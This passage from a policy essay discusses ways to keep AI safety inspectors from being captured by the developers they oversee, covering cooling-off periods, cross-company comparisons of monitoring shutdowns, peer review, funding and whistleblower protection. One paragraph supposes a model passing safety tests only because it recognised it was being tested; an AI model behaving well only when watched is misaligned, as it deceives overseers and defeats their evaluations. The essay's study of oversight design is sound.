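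An easier option is to rotate inspectors within one developer, for example from its training runs to its security. Inspectors then examine something new without carrying the developer's secrets to another company. This does less to prevent capture, since they still spend time with the same people.

Wills also suggests a cooling-off period of several years before a supervisor can work for a company they supervised. This reduces material capture. In the earlier invented example, the job paid $700,000 a year more than the alternative, so a three-year ban would cost someone who planned to take the job $2.1 million. Honest experts would lose this income too, and many might never join the agency. Their skills would also become outdated quickly while they waited.

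The ban is less burdensome if it covers only the inspected developer, because the expert can still work for a competitor. But developers fear that inspectors who move to a competitor will take trade secrets with them. Banning both kinds of move would leave former inspectors with almost nowhere in the industry to work. A shorter, paid ban for only the few people who sign off on assessments seems a better compromise.

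### Off-site work and comparisons

Working off-site reduces cultural capture, but supervisors learn less about how a developer's staff behave day to day. Remote inspection may suit AI developers because almost everything is digital, but remote access to a model's internal workings would give hackers another way in. Wills warns that supervisors could become targets for cyberattacks.

To avoid spending every day among the developer's staff, supervisors could read documents and ordinary logs at their own agency and visit the developer to examine the most sensitive material. During those visits, they could work in a separate room on equipment the agency had checked.

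Horizontal examinations, which compare several companies on one issue, make supervisors less dependent on any one company for information. For instance, supervisors might ask every developer how often it switched off its monitoring system during the past three months. If one developer calls ten shutdowns unavoidable and the others had none, supervisors have good reason to doubt its explanation.

This kind of examination looks less deeply at each company, and comparisons among a handful of developers prove little on their own. The developers may also define an interruption differently from one another, or all share a mistaken belief, as the nuclear industry did about leaks before Davis-Besse. Government supervisors are best placed to make these comparisons because they could see every developer's records without passing them to a competitor. OpenAI's 2026 pilots, by contrast, gave each private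 evaluator a different subject.

### Second agencies, reviewers and dissenters

If two agencies oversee the same developer, the developer has to win over both to escape scrutiny. Suppose each agency has a 30% chance of missing a fault because it trusts the developer too much. If their errors were independent, both would miss the fault only 9% of the time. In practice, they would read many of the same company reports and hire from the same small group of experts, so they would often make the same mistakes.

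Overlap also divides scarce staff, and each agency may assume the other has checked. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change to the 737 MAX's software, but other offices did not. CAISSI is so small that splitting its work between two agencies could leave both too weak to challenge anyone. Wills's suggestion would work better once one agency had enough experts.

Peer review needs fewer people, because an outside organisation would examine how supervisors reached their conclusions without supervising the developer. Like a back-check, it could catch honest mistakes if the reviewers did not share the supervisors' assumptions. In AI, it is hard to find reviewers who understand the technology but have no close ties to the developer. American and British testers could review each other's work, but their governments would have to agree on how to protect secrets, and each might be reluctant to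 criticise an ally.

Wills also recommends hiring for intellectual diversity. An AI agency could recruit accident investigators, security specialists and financial auditors as well as machine learning researchers. Recruits from outside machine learning would be less likely to identify with the developer's engineers, and Kwak lists such identification as a cause of cultural capture. Those without technical training might at first rely more on the developer to explain what they saw. The evidence for choosing inspectors by background is also weak, as the study of Australian nursing home inspectors showed. Mixed teams, in which a researcher can explain a model and an auditor can question the paperwork, seem more promising than quotas for any one profession.

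The last item on the list is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the team's conclusion. This is inexpensive and loses none of the team's knowledge. It is especially useful in AI because a model that passes a safety test might be safe, or might have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Each time a model passed, the devil's advocate could argue for the second explanation and make the team produce evidence against it.

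Colleagues may stop listening to someone whose job is to object. The role should therefore rotate within the team, and the agency should keep the objections on file. If a danger the team dismissed turns out to be real, a reviewer can check whether anyone had raised it.

### Payment, publication and protected employees

Wills's list does not change who chooses and pays private verifiers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could assign licensed verifiers at random, much as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment would also keep officials from choosing a lenient verifier for a company they liked. At first there may be only two or three qualified verifiers, and some will lack experience with the developer they are assigned.

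The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend the fee to pay for verification.

A common fund gives influence to whoever controls it. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an oversight body that the industry would fund but a government agency would supervise. The body could pay market wages, which would reduce both the shortage of experts and the attraction of a job at a developer. Each member company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors, and developers could lend it staff to help write audit rules. Because those staff would be working on rules that bind their own employers, the proposal would be safer if they could advise on the rules but not approve them.

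Giving verifiers a right to publish would make it harder for a developer to suppress a finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the redacted report, and the verifier has no separate right to publish its own. But developers may be less open with someone who can publish what they learn. Congress could let verifiers publish their overall conclusion immediately and delay only the technical details that might help attackers.

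Verifiers also need employees who will talk to them. The bill gives verifiers access to a developer's staff but does not protect those staff from dismissal. The sponsors' June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed a section against retaliation towards AI whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act has no such section. This seems a serious omission after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. An employee could report a serious incident confidentially through the bill's channel for members of the public, but that would not protect them if the developer found out.

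A verifier could routinely interview many employees, making it harder for managers to guess which ones asked to talk. If it interviews 20 engineers, including two who asked, the meetings alone do not identify those two. This takes more time, but a developer that lets its staff speak freely should have little reason to object.

### A seat for public-interest groups

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company. A company that had won over its regulator would have to win over the group as well. Unlike a second agency, the group would not answer to the government, so it could also object to political interference.

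The proposal would be difficult to apply to AI. A developer would be reluctant to show an advocacy group how it trains its models, and the government might not want the group to learn about possible weapons. A few representatives with security clearance could read the full reports and attend meetings, but they could not tell the group's members much of what they learned. They would also need technical help and might rely on the developer for it.

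Deciding which group gets the seat would be hard. Some groups care most about catastrophes and others about civil rights, which the industry's own proposals may neglect, according to the paper Bogen co-wrote. Some also have donors or former colleagues at AI developers. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies could capture public-interest groups too, and wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role. For AI, a fixed term and public disclosure of each group's funding would make it easier to replace a group that had grown too close to a developer.
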